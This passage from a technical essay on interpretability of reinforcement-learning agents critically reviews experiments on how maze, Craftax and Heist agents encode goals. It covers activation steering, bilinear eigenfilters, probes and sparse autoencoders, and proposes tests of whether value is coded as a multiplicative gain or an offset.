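Turner also tried the cheese vector on the other agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Subtracting it worked on every agent that went out of its way for cheese, though the result was ambiguous for one that rarely did. The technique is therefore not specific to a single network.

### Do the channels encode value or position?

Mini and colleagues describe the circuits that use these channels as goal-motivation circuits. Nearly all their findings would be the same if the channels encoded only the cheese's position and later layers produced the motivation to reach it.

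Experiments with one object and one reward can't show whether a channel's activation depends on the object's value. The peak of 0.6 in channel 55 could reflect the cheese's value, at 0.06 for each of its 10 points, or it could be 0.6 whatever the cheese is worth. Both would give the same peak in every maze, because the cheese is always worth 10 points. If a network had learned about a second cheese worth 5 points, the peak for that cheese would be 0.3 if it depended on value and 0.6 if it didn't. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* therefore extends the work to an agent with several goals.

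The experimenters used a peak of +5.5 instead of the natural 0.6 because the larger number attracted the agent more. So the later layers respond to the height of the peak, at least when it is that high. But this doesn't show that the height represents an object's value in the unedited network, where a higher peak could just mean a clearer detection of cheese. Scaling the natural response by a chosen factor is a better test of how the later layers use it.

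Some evidence suggests that part of the cheese's importance arises after this layer. The edit attracted the agent much more strongly to some squares than to others, and the height of the peak in channel 55 can't explain this because the edit was always the same size. The later layers, perhaps together with the unedited channels, must treat the same peak differently depending on where it is. A weakness of this argument is that the agent has to overcome its tendency to head for the corner for longer when the target is far off its usual route, which could explain some of the difference.

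### Decomposing the weights of a bilinear network

Editing a channel shows whether it affects the agent's moves, but not how the network computes that channel. This is hard to work out from the weights. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based* (2024) explains that nonlinearities applied to each unit separately obscure how the weights relate inputs to outputs. With ReLUs, the image determines which units are active, so the same weights compute a different linear function for different images.

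Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, replaced the ReLU with a multiplication. Each channel has two filters, $u$ and $v$. Let $x$ be the patch of the input that they cover, written as a list of numbers. The channel's output is then

$$(u \cdot x)(v \cdot x) = x^\top B x, \qquad B = \tfrac{1}{2}(uv^\top + vu^\top)$$

$B$ is a symmetric matrix, so standard linear algebra can break it into perpendicular directions $f_i$ with strengths $\lambda_i$. Oozeer and colleagues call these directions eigenfilters. The output becomes

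$$x^\top B x = \sum_i \lambda_i (f_i \cdot x)^2$$

For a patch of two numbers, let $u = (1, 1)$ and $v = (1, -1)$. The output is $(x_1 + x_2)(x_1 - x_2) = x_1^2 - x_2^2$. One eigenfilter responds to the first number and raises the output, and the other responds to the second number and lowers it. If the patch is $(3, 1)$, the filters give $4 \times 2 = 8$ and the eigenfilters give $9 - 1 = 8$. The decomposition is exact for every patch, and calculating it requires only the weights, without running the network.

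The bilinear version of a simplified IMPALA network learned the easy levels of Maze, Heist, Plunder and Dodgeball about as well as the version with ReLUs. Oozeer and colleagues then trained probes on the bilinear maze agent to detect cheese at position (8, 14), using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without any cheese. The probes' F1 scores, which penalise both missed cheese and false alarms, were over 99 per cent at every stage along the main path through the convolutional layers, but no more than about 81 per cent in the fully connected layers that follow. The score was already over 99 per cent after the first convolution, when the network has barely begun to process the image, so a high score is weak evidence that the agent uses the information.

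To connect the probe to the network's weights, they split it into pairs of patterns, each with one pattern over channels and one over positions. The strongest pair accounted for 30 per cent of the variance in the probe's weights, and 16 pairs accounted for 90 per cent. They then combined the matrices $B$ of the preceding layer's channels, weighted by the strongest channel pattern. The eigenfilters of this combined matrix show which input patterns push that layer's output towards the probe's direction.

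In the second bilinear convolution, the strongest positive eigenfilter responded most strongly at the cheese but also to other things. The strongest negative eigenfilter cancelled much of the response to those other things and left the response to the cheese, so the two together acted as a cheese detector.

Oozeer and colleagues present this as a way to validate probes causally, since an experimenter can remove an eigenfilter and see what the agent does. The removals they report are less specific. When they kept two eigenfilters for each channel, the agent solved mazes as well as before, but this removed nothing, because a product of two filters has at most two eigenfilters with non-zero strength. When they kept only one, the agent made some wrong moves and took longer. They also showed that the agent could still solve nearly all the mazes with only the strongest direction for each action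 in the last layer.

Neither experiment removes the probe's own direction. A direct test of the cheese probe would remove the eigenfilters that feed it and check whether the agent then overlooks cheese at (8, 14) but still finds it elsewhere. The eigenfilters are a plausible account of how the network detects cheese, but whether the agent needs them remains untested.

The multiplication also changes how a layer's output responds when its input is scaled. If every number in a patch grows by a factor of 1.5, a bilinear convolution's output grows by a factor of 2.25, and a ReLU convolution's grows by a factor of 1.5 if it has no added constants. A value code found in a bilinear agent may therefore have a different form in a plain IMPALA agent.

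### An agent that steering could only partly redirect

The maze agent has to find one object, which appears in nearly every frame. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an attempt to redirect an agent in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters, and earns rewards for many different achievements. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters and access to its past observations. It trained with PPO for a billion steps and received a symbolic description of the game instead of pixels.

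The experimenter trained linear probes to predict what the agent would do next, such as which item it would gather or which achievement it would complete. These probes were accurate, but so were probes trained only on the raw observation. The agent's surroundings and inventory often make the best next step clear. Adding the probes' directions to the agent's activations did not make it pursue other goals.

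Edits along probe directions can work in other agents. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that similar edits made an agent for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban form and carry out worse plans. The Craftax result shows why probes need a baseline, but the Craftax agent may still represent its goals in a way that linear probes can't find.

Changing the weights worked better. The experimenter trained copies of the Craftax agent for another 50 million steps, each with a single reward, such as for killing cows or making torches, while discouraging large changes to the weights. They then copied the weights that had changed most back into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new reward. When they transferred the weights for two rewards at once,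 the agent mostly pursued both.

Across training runs with different seeds, the same reward changed many of the same weights, so the selection was not arbitrary. But each set of weights served a particular goal, and there was no common set that could be redirected to any chosen goal. The write-up interprets the sets as reflexes that become stronger or weaker, not as parts of a long-term planner. Transferring the weights is enough to create a preference, but the original preferences may depend on other weights, so I would not draw conclusions about the agent's original goals from this alone.

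### Comparisons that an edit needs

An edit can change an agent's route simply by disrupting the network. One way to check for this is to add a random vector of the same size. When the maze experimenters added random numbers of about the same magnitude as the cheese vector's entries, the agent's moves became somewhat incoherent. When they subtracted the cheese vector instead, the agent headed competently for the corner.

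At this layer, one pixel of the image can affect at most 100 of the 256 positions in a channel, so the cheese vector is concentrated around the cheese. Random numbers at every position also disturb the rest of the maze. Shuffling the cheese vector's entries among the channels at each position would give a closer match, because it would keep both the vector's length and its location.

Making the same edit in other channels would also be a useful comparison, because if a value of +5.5 attracted the agent in any channel, the result would be little evidence about channel 55 in particular. Resampling provides some evidence that channel 55 is different. Replacing channel 55 alone changed the action probabilities by 0.18 per cent with the cheese in the same place and 0.31 per cent with it elsewhere. For channel 52, picked at random, both figures were 0.06 per cent.

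The experimenter also has to check that the agent can still navigate, because an agent that no longer reaches the cheese may have stopped pursuing it, stopped detecting it or lost the ability to navigate a maze. Subtracting the cheese vector raised the probability of moving towards the corner at the decision square and left the probability of other moves about the same, so a general loss of ability is unlikely. Mazes without cheese provide another check, because removing a cheese-specific signal should change little there.

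The hardest requirement to meet is keeping activations within their normal range. The value of +5.5 is about nine times the usual peak in channel 55. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many kinds of intervention push activations away from those the network normally produces. This can be harmless, but it can also produce the behaviour the experimenter expected through pathways the network doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

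*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, includes a check for unusual activations. It records the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of a component's activations on normal inputs, and then calculates the Mahalanobis distance of an edited activation $a$:

$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}$$

For a single activation, $D$ is the number of standard deviations it lies from the mean, and the library flags anything above 2. That threshold is too low for many activations at once. With 128 normally distributed activations, $D$ is typically about 11 even for ordinary inputs, so the experimenter should set the threshold from unedited runs.

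The library labels a flagged edit as pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output. Editing the right mechanism would also produce a large effect, so this label can't establish whether the edit did so. Repeating the edit with natural values is a safer test. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) recommends resampling because it changes the distribution of activations relatively little. In the maze agent, resampling used values that each channel had produced in a real maze, and it often redirected the agent in the same way as the artificial peak. The combination of channels from two mazes could still be unusual, but the extreme value of +5.5 alone would not explain both results.

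## An agent with several goals that reuses the same channels

The maze agent had only one kind of object to find, so its cheese channels can't show how a network handles a second kind. A master's student at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, studied this with Heist, the Procgen game with coloured keys and locks. A level has up to three keys, and the locks force the agent to collect them in the order blue, green, red before it can reach the gem, which gives the only reward.

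The student concluded that the same channels respond to all four objects, with no separate channels for each, and that the level of activation shows which object the agent is pursuing, which would be a shared-magnitude code.

The network has the same reduced design as the CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020), with five convolutional layers instead of fifteen. Most of the experiments concern four of these layers, which are, in order from the image, conv1a, conv2a, conv3a and conv4a. Three fully connected layers, fc1 to fc3, follow the convolutional layers. The student trained the agent with PPO for about 800 million steps. The small network did not learn a successful policy from a fixed set of levels, so the game kept generating new ones. By the end of training, the agent averaged 9.99 out of a possible 10 points.

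In a level with three locks, the three keys and the gem all have the same object value. If any key is missing, the agent can't reach the gem and gets nothing, so the whole expected return depends on each key as much as on the gem. Any difference between the network's responses to these objects must come from something else, such as their colours or their places in the sequence.

### Swapping the object at the end of a corridor

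The first experiment used a T-shaped maze with the agent at the base and one object at the end of an arm. The agent walked through the maze once. At every step, the student made four versions of the frame that differed only in whether the object was the blue key, the green key, the red key or the gem, and ran the network on each. The student then averaged each channel's activation over all positions in the image, which gave one number per channel, step and object.

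In the channels where the objects differed most, these averages formed roughly parallel lines over the walk. The correlation between the lines for different objects averaged 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a. The student took this to mean that the network processes all four objects in almost the same way and changes only the level.

The correlations should be high under any code, because the four frames differ in only one small object. A channel that responds to the agent's position will vary in nearly the same way in all four. Suppose a channel's average rises through 1, 2, 3 and 4 as the agent walks, and a blue key adds 0.5 while the other objects add nothing. The values for the blue key are then 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, which correlate perfectly with the values for each of the other three objects. Yet of the four objects, this channel detects only the blue key, as in a dedicated-channel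 code.

A fifth version of the frame, with nothing at the end of the arm, would help distinguish shared channels from dedicated ones. In a shared channel, several objects' lines should differ from this baseline by different amounts, whereas in a dedicated channel only one object's line should differ.

Averaging over positions also hides where the response is. On a grid of 64 positions, the average is 0.1 whether the response is 6.4 at the object and zero elsewhere, or 0.1 everywhere. An object detector would produce the first pattern, while the second is a change across the whole map.

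Colour could also explain the separate response levels. The keys differ mainly in colour, so a filter that weights the red, green and blue values of the image unequally will respond to them at different levels even without training. Testing an untrained network would show how much of the separation exists before training. Training a second agent on game levels where the red key comes first would show whether the response levels follow the colours or the order of the keys. A separate test is needed to determine whether the parallel lines reflect a gain or an offset.

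### Adding the same number everywhere

If the activation level determines which object the network pursues, changing the level should change the choice. The student built a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks, and varied which object was in which arm. The unedited agent collected the blue key first 93 per cent of the time.

Keys are useless without locks, so the agent could have gone straight to the gem. Its preference for blue is a habit from training, much like the habit of collecting surplus keys in the experiments of Langosco and colleagues. With a discount factor of 0.999, a 20-step detour to a key reduces the value of the gem's 10 points by only 0.2.

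The student then added the same number to every activation in a layer, across all channels and positions, and repeated this with a range of numbers.

| Layer | Offset | First choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12.2% |
| conv1a | Best for the gem | Gem, 50% |

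The agent still navigated well, although it more often collected nothing at the extremes. The student had also tried using differences in activations to steer the agent towards or away from particular objects, as the maze experimenters did with cheese, but this gave much less precise control.

It may seem odd that such a crude edit can send the agent to the green key, since a number added everywhere contains no information about where that key is. Consider a unit in the next layer that multiplies its inputs $x_i$ by weights $w_i$ and adds a constant $b$. If there is no ReLU in between, adding $\delta$ to every input gives

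$$z = b + \sum_i w_i (x_i + \delta) = \Bigl(b + \delta \sum_i w_i\Bigr) + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

This is the same unit with a different constant. If the unit's weights add up to 0.5, an offset of 4.8 raises the constant by 2.4. Except near the edges of the image, the edit therefore has the same effect as changing the next layer's thresholds.

The agent can find the green key because the network still represents its position, even when the unedited agent would head for the blue one. The new thresholds determine which key the agent heads for. This is evidence of how easily the agent's choice can change, but it doesn't show that the network normally makes the choice by raising or lowering the level of a whole layer.

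The student proposes that activations are strongly negative early in an episode and rise as the agent collects objects, so a positive offset would make the network behave as though the blue key were already gone. The switch from blue to green in conv4a fits this well. But if activations rose steadily with each goal, a larger positive offset should lead to the red key and then to the gem. In conv4a, the agent instead chose red most often with a negative offset, and the student could only suggest that the values might somehow wrap around. In conv2a, red came with a positive offset. The student acknowledges that it is hard to predict which offset will lead to which object, which would have been possible with a simple scale from the first goal to the last.

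### Negative regions in the map

To find out why the level changes, the student tracked the channel averages through whole episodes in normal levels. In the six channels that varied most, the average jumped whenever the agent collected an object. Channel 18 in conv4a began an episode at −12.6 and ended it at −0.8. Its map was strongly negative along the corridors in areas where the agent still had to go. When the agent collected an object, the region around it rose to near zero.

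The student calls this spatial gating and describes it in two ways. In the first, negative activation suppresses goals that the agent should not pursue yet, and the suppression lifts as the agent completes each goal. In the second, negative activation marks places worth visiting. If an experimenter sets a negative region to zero, the place should become more attractive to the agent under the first description, but the agent should lose interest in it under the second.

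The student tried this in the cross maze by setting activations to zero in three of the four arms. The agent went to the remaining arm every time. In one example, it ignored the blue key and collected the green one. When the student shuffled the objects among the arms, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms.

This contradicts the idea of suppression and fits that of a mark. A normal episode also fits a mark better, because the region that rises to zero surrounds the object the agent has just collected, whereas a lifted suppression should appear around the next object. The student does not reconcile the two descriptions in the published summary, but explains the zeroing experiment as removing the signal that marks those places as worth visiting.

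If negative activation marks the remaining places, the channels form a priority map with the sign reversed. Such a map would not explain why the agent goes to the blue key first, because it marks all those places at once. Either the negative activation differs in strength around the next object, or other channels or later layers determine the order.

The student also looked for the most important channels by removing channels from the edit one at a time and keeping only those the edit needed. Setting 13 of the 32 channels to zero was enough to keep the agent out of an arm in every trial, whatever the arm contained. Leaving one of the 13 out of the edit lowered the success rate by up to 25 per cent. The signal is therefore spread across many of the layer's channels.

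A simpler explanation for the agent's avoidance is that setting 13 channels to zero across an entire arm may erase the object from the network's representation. An agent that detects only one object will go to it, whether the network uses a priority map, a shared-magnitude code or a dedicated channel for each object. Zero is within the normal range for a single activation, so this edit is more natural than a large offset, but a block of zeros across many channels could still be unusual. Copying in the activations from the same maze with that arm empty would show how the agent behaves when the object is missing. To test for a mark, the experimenter would have to remove the negative activation while leaving the object detectable.

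### Can later layers see the negative values?

The ReLU makes the role of the negative regions harder to understand. A ReLU cannot output −12.6, so the student must have recorded these activations before any ReLU that follows the convolution, though the published summary does not give the exact point. If a ReLU came directly after the convolution, it would turn both −12.6 and −0.8 into zero, and later layers could not use this channel's negative values to tell an early stage from a late one.

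The offset experiment would then need a different explanation. Adding 4.8 to −12.6 gives −7.8, and a ReLU turns both values into zero. The edit would still change the ReLU's output for activations above −4.8, so it could redirect the agent through other positions or channels, but not by making the most negative regions look like those of a later stage.

Setting negative values to zero before a ReLU would also have no effect, because the ReLU already does this. Since the agent did change course, either the negative values reach the later layers in some form, or the edit worked by removing positive values in the same region. For example, a pooling step that squared its inputs before any ReLU would turn large negative values into large positive ones. Such a step might also explain why both positive and negative offsets can redirect the agent.

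The experimenter could settle much of this by setting only the negative activations in an arm to zero, and then only the positive ones. If a ReLU comes next, the first edit will have no effect.

### Stage, value or what is left on the screen

Even if the negative values matter, their rise during an episode does not necessarily represent value. The state value of a successful agent changes little during a level. With a discount factor of 0.999, a level that takes 100 steps starts with a state value of about 9 and ends near 10. This increase is gradual, because collecting a key that the agent was almost certain to collect barely changes the expected return. Channel 18 changes by a factor of nearly 16 and jumps when objects disappear, so it matches state value poorly.

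The number of remaining goals and the number of remaining objects both fit better. When the agent takes a key, the key disappears from its place in the maze, so a filter with negative weights for keys would produce a negative region around the key until the agent took it. The region can be much wider than the key because each unit in a late convolutional layer receives input from a large part of the image.

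An experimenter could separate these possibilities by showing the agent a key that is no longer useful, such as a green key whose lock is already open at the start of the level. A channel that detects keys should still respond to this one, while a channel that tracks useful goals should not. The agent may have learned to collect every key, however, so the experimenter would first have to check that it ignores useless ones.

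### What the target probes detect

The student trained linear probes to predict which object the agent had to collect next and in which direction it should move.

| Probe for | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next object | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

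The student interprets this as two phases, in which the convolutional layers identify the goal and the fully connected layers work out how to reach it. The accuracy for the next object does fall after conv4a. The evidence for the second phase is weaker, because the accuracy for direction was already 63.6 per cent in conv3a and rose to only 67.3 per cent in fc2.

A probe can also predict the next object without finding any representation of a goal. The order is fixed, so the visible keys determine which object comes next. Let $b$, $g$ and $r$ each be 1 if the blue, green or red key is still in the maze and 0 if it isn't. A linear probe could give the four objects the following scores and choose the highest:

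$$\text{blue: } 4b \qquad \text{green: } 2g \qquad \text{red: } r \qquad \text{gem: } 0.5$$

At the start, the scores are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, so the probe predicts blue. After the agent takes the blue key, that key's score drops to 0 and the probe predicts green. The scores give the correct prediction at every stage, and also in levels with fewer keys. An accuracy of 96.6 per cent in conv2a may therefore show only that an early layer can detect three coloured keys.

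To test this, the experimenter could use an offset in conv2a to steer the agent to the red key while the blue key is still there, and then apply the probe to conv4a. If the probe predicts red, it tracks the goal the agent is pursuing. If it predicts blue, it probably tracks which keys are visible. The offset also disturbs the activations, so the experimenter would need to check that the probe still works when an offset is applied but the agent's choice stays the same.

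The lowest accuracies in the table should also be interpreted with caution. The student reports that individual channels in conv1a are highly specialised, with five detecting blue keys at over 90 per cent accuracy, five detecting red keys and three detecting the gem. A linear probe on the whole layer uses all of these channels, so its 20.0 per cent accuracy can't mean the information is missing. The probe may have trained badly. The channel results could also be misleading if they count only the blue keys a channel identifies correctly, because a classifier that always answers "blue" would score 100 per cent. If the specialised channels are real, the network begins with something like a dedicated-channel code for colours and only later combines them.

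The results for fc3 are just as puzzling. This layer produces the final action probabilities, and the agent moves competently through almost every level. A probe should be able to predict the direction of the agent's moves from those probabilities, yet the reported accuracy is close to chance. The student says the information is lost as the network compresses it into actions and values. A failure of the probe seems more likely, unless "direction" in this test means something other than the agent's next move.

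### Editing one channel at a single position

The uniform offset changes thousands of activations at once. For a narrower test, the student used a maze with an object at the end of each of four arms, set one channel at one position to a chosen value, and recorded which object the agent pursued. In conv4a, setting the same channel to different ranges of values could redirect the agent to different objects. This seems to show directly that the activation level identifies the object.

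However, most of these edits needed values well beyond the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations, so the ranges that select green or red may never occur during play. The student accepts this and says the results describe structure in the learned weights, not the network's natural behaviour. The experiment that set arms to zero would then be the stronger causal evidence, though it may simply have erased the objects.

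The edit also attracts the agent to a place. If the green key was in the arm where the student made the edit, the agent's move towards that arm counted as a choice of the green key. The student would have to swap the objects' places between trials to show that a range of values corresponds to green keys rather than to a particular arm.

### Looking for hidden object features

A channel can respond to several objects because it takes part in several unrelated features, which researchers call polysemanticity. The four objects could then have separate features even if no channel responded to only one of them. Each feature would be a mixture of channels, such as a strong response in channel 3 and a weak one in channel 20. These separate features would look like a shared code to anyone who examined the channels one by one.

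The student trained sparse autoencoders on conv3a and conv4a to look for such features. At each position, the SAE takes the list of channel activations $x$ and computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Here $f$ contains the strengths of the SAE's features, which must be zero or positive, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$. Let $d_i$ be the column of $W_d$ that belongs to feature $i$. Training reduces

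$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second encourages the SAE to use few features at a time. Each SAE had four times as many features as its layer had channels, or 128 features for a 32-channel layer. The student trained five SAEs for each layer to check that the results were stable.

The SAE reconstructions explained close to 100 per cent of the variance, and an agent that used them achieved 99.6 per cent of its usual performance for conv4a and 102 per cent for conv3a. But the student did not find separate features for the objects. Like the channels, the SAE features had different levels at different stages of the game. When the student edited features one at a time, setting a single feature to different values redirected the agent to different objects. The student concluded that the shared code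 is a real property of the network and not a product of polysemanticity.

This conclusion depends on how sparse the SAEs were. An SAE with 128 features can copy 32 channels exactly by using two features per channel. One copies the channel's positive values, and the other copies its negative values with the sign reversed. An activation of −12.6 then becomes a feature strength of 12.6, which the decoder turns back into −12.6. Such a copy would reproduce every pattern in the original channels, including the results of the edits, without separating anything.

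The penalty discourages copying only if $\lambda$ is large enough. The number of active features at each position would help show whether copying occurred, since a full copy would have about 32. The published summary does not give this number. Excellent reconstruction alone can't rule out a copy, because a copy would also reconstruct the layer well.

The editing test can also mislead because a feature that responds only to blue keys during normal play might still send the agent to a green key when an experimenter forces the feature to an extreme value. To find object-specific features, the experimenter should instead record which objects activate each feature at their own locations in unedited frames. The T-shaped maze, with its four versions of each frame, would suit this well.

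There are also signs that SAEs need adjustment for this kind of network. *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026) applied them to a deep Q-network that had learned a simple task, and found some interpretable features but also many dead ones, which never activate. Dead features leave an SAE with fewer features for separating objects than its size suggests. The failure to find object-specific features in the Heist agent is some evidence that it has none, but it would be stronger evidence if the same SAEs could recover such features in a network known to have them.

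### One agent in one game

These experiments all used one game and a reduced network. The student warns that a full IMPALA network or a transformer could solve Heist differently, and says the most important next step is to replicate the work in other games and architectures. Most of the results also come from a single checkpoint out of the 60 saved during training. The negative regions appeared at other checkpoints, but the roles of individual channels drifted, so channel 18 may have behaved differently earlier or later. An agent trained from another random seed could differ further, as colour preferences did between seeds in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments.

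The student suggests that networks may represent goals differently when they have more than one, because the maze agent had dedicated cheese channels and the Heist agent apparently shares its channels between goals. The comparison is weak because cheese was the maze agent's only goal, so a channel that responds to any goal object would also have looked like a cheese channel.

The CoinRun agent is a better comparison, since it had the same reduced design and learned about several kinds of objects. Most of the features its developers found through attribution were close to single channels. The task may explain the difference. The CoinRun agent has to approach coins and avoid buzzsaws, while the Heist agent walks to every object in turn. In the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, features separate two objects along an additional direction only if the outputs have to treat them differently,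 and Heist may require fewer such distinctions.

The methods also differ. The CoinRun study attributed the critic's estimate to channels at individual positions, whereas the Heist study averaged activations over the whole image. Applying the CoinRun factorisation to the Heist agent would show whether its objects share channels by that measure too.

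## Testing whether the code is a multiplicative gain

In the Heist agent, the same channels reached different levels for different objects. Either a gain or an offset could produce this. They differ in what happens when the response to an object gets stronger or weaker for some other reason. Let $s$ be a view of an object, including its position and how much of it is visible, and let $v$ be the object's value. A simple model of one channel is

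$$r(s,v) = g(v)\,f(s) + b(v)$$

Here $f(s)$ is the response at some reference value, where $g = 1$ and $b = 0$. A pure gain changes only $g$, and a pure offset changes only $b$. A network can also change both, as attention seems to do in V1.

Suppose a channel responds to a key at four positions, and the key then becomes more valuable.

| Position | Old response | After a gain of 1.5 | After an offset of 2 |
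|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 10 |

Plotting the new responses against the old ones gives a straight line in both cases. The gain's line has a slope of 1.5 and an intercept of 0, and the offset's line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 2. The correlation between old and new responses is 1 either way, because points on any rising straight line have a correlation of 1. We therefore can't tell from the high correlations between Heist's objects whether the code is a gain or an offset.

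*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* also describes the objects' lines as parallel, which a gain can produce as well as an offset. Each line is an average over the whole image, which contains the moving agent as well as the object. If the object adds a steady 0.5 to that average, a gain of 1.5 on its response raises this to 0.75 at every step, so the gap between the lines stays at 0.25. The gap would widen as the lines rise only if the object's own contribution rose too.

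The fit therefore needs views that change the object's own response, for example by partly hiding the object or fading it into the background. It also needs a baseline, the response to the same frame without the object. The maze agent's channel 55 is usually about −0.2 away from the cheese and 0.6 at it, so the cheese adds 0.8. A gain of 1.5 on that addition would give a peak of 1.0. The same gain on the whole channel would give a peak of 0.9 and lower the rest of the map to −0.3. In V4, attention scaled the response to the stimulus but not the resting activity, so an experimenter should report the object's response and the baseline separately.

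### How a ReLU distorts the fit

A ReLU can make an offset look like a gain. Suppose the inputs to a ReLU at four positions are −1, 1, 3 and 5, so its outputs are 0, 1, 3 and 5. Raising every input by 2 changes the outputs to 1, 3, 5 and 7. The best-fitting line for predicting the new outputs from the original ones has a slope of 1.15 and an intercept of 1.41. Someone who looked only at the slope would report a gain of 15 per cent, although the inputs were shifted and not multiplied.

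The distortion comes from the position where the ReLU cut the response off at zero. Leaving that position out gives the correct slope of 1 and intercept of 2. Recording the activations before the ReLU is safer still, although later layers receive only the ReLU's output.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a pure gain in one layer can look like a mixture in the next. Suppose a unit receives inputs of 2, 4, 6 and 8 and adds a constant of −1, so its outputs are 1, 3, 5 and 7. If an earlier gain turns the inputs into 3, 6, 9 and 12, the outputs become 2, 5, 8 and 11. Fitting the new outputs against the old ones still gives a slope of 1.5, but also an intercept of 0.5, because the gain scaled the inputs but not the constant. The fit should therefore start at the earliest layer where the responses differ.

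### Many views and several values

With more than two values, the responses of one channel form a table with a row for each view and a column for each value. Under a pure gain, every column is a multiple of the same list $f(s)$. Such a table has rank one, so in any two rows and two columns, the products along the two diagonals are equal. For the first two positions in the example, the gain gives equal products, $2 \times 6 = 4 \times 3$, while the offset gives unequal ones, $2 \times 6 = 12$ and $4 \times 4 = 16$.

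The usual way to test a large table is to find the rank-one table that fits it best and calculate how much of the sum of squares it explains. A high figure can mislead. In the offset example, the best rank-one table explains 99.7 per cent, because all the responses are positive and both columns rise together. A gain and an offset are easier to tell apart if the analyst also subtracts each column's mean:

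| | Old response | Gain | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 7.5 | 7 |
| Differences from the mean | −3, −1, 1, 3 | −4.5, −1.5, 1.5, 4.5 | −3, −1, 1, 3 |

Subtracting the means removes $b(v)$, so the ratio between the centered columns is $g(v)$. If the centered columns are not multiples of one another, the object's value has changed which views the channel prefers, and neither a gain nor an offset describes the change. An analyst can compare the models fairly by fitting them to some entries of the table and checking how well each one predicts the rest.

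A gain can pass this test without being a value signal, because a simple brightness filter would also respond to a bright key and a dim one in a fixed ratio from every view.

### The size of a channel is arbitrary

For any positive $k$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(kx) = k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so multiplying a channel's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the agent's behavior. In a network with residual units, the same holds if every layer that writes to or reads from the channel gets the matching change. A response of 40 in one channel is therefore not evidence that it matters more than a response of 4 in another.

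This rescaling preserves a shared gain but not a shared offset. The red key drives three channels at 4, 2 and 0. If we make the first channel ten times larger, a gain of 1.5 takes it from 40 to 60, which is still a factor of 1.5. But an offset that used to add 1 to every channel now adds 10 to the first and 1 to each of the others. So channels can share a gain whatever units each one uses, but whether they share an offset depends on those units.

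Choosing channels by how much they vary has the same problem. The Heist study displayed the channels with the highest variance between objects, and a channel that goes from 40 to 60 has 100 times the variance of one that goes from 4 to 6. Dividing each channel's activation by its standard deviation over ordinary frames would remove the advantage of channels with larger activations.

The units can also change when an agent is retrained, so comparing two objects within each network is better than comparing one object across networks. In the linear network, when the first object's value rose from 3 to 8 and the second's stayed at 4, the ratio of the two responses rose from 0.75 to 2. This exactly matched the ratio of the values, even though the response to the second object fell.

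### Scaling the response to one object

Even a perfect fit shows only that the response grows with value. To find out whether later layers treat a larger response as a more important object, the experimenter has to change its size during a run. Let $A_{\text{with}}$ be a layer's activations for the current frame, and $A_{\text{without}}$ those for the same frame with the object erased. The edited activations are

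$$A_\alpha = A_{\text{without}} + \alpha\,(A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}})$$

A factor $\alpha$ of 1 leaves the network unchanged, 0 removes its response to the object, and 1.5 increases that response by half. The edit preserves the pattern across channels, unlike the Heist student's sweep, which set one activation at one location to a series of fixed values.

Brown and Young's preference scores provide a way to test whether the code is a multiplicative gain. If two objects both have a score of 2, and an object's score is proportional to $\alpha$, the choices should follow a specific curve.

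| Factor on object A | Score of A | Score of B | Agent chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 27% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 88% |

This is a dose-response test, and the shape of the curve matters more than any single point. The log odds should rise linearly, by 1 for every 0.5 added to the factor. If only half of A's score depends on the edited channels, the line will be half as steep and a factor of 1.5 will give 62 per cent. A flat line would mean that, within the range tested, the output of later layers depends on whether the object is present but not on how strong the response is.

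The formula assumes proportionality, which probably fails for small factors. A factor of 0 erases the object, yet the formula would give it a score of 0, which on Brown and Young's scale means the agent is as likely to reach it as to run out of time. Factors near 1 are more informative. An object the agent avoids is also worth testing. A stronger response to a trap should make the agent avoid it more. If the agent walks into the trap more often, the edit is probably just attracting the agent to places with high activity.

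The best scaling factor is one the network itself produces. If the response to a 10-point key is naturally 1.5 times as large as the response to a 2-point key, then multiplying the weaker response by 1.5 should make the agent indifferent between the two keys when they are equally far away. Dividing the stronger response by 1.5 instead should have the same effect. If the agent still prefers the 10-point key in both tests, the gain is at most part of the code.

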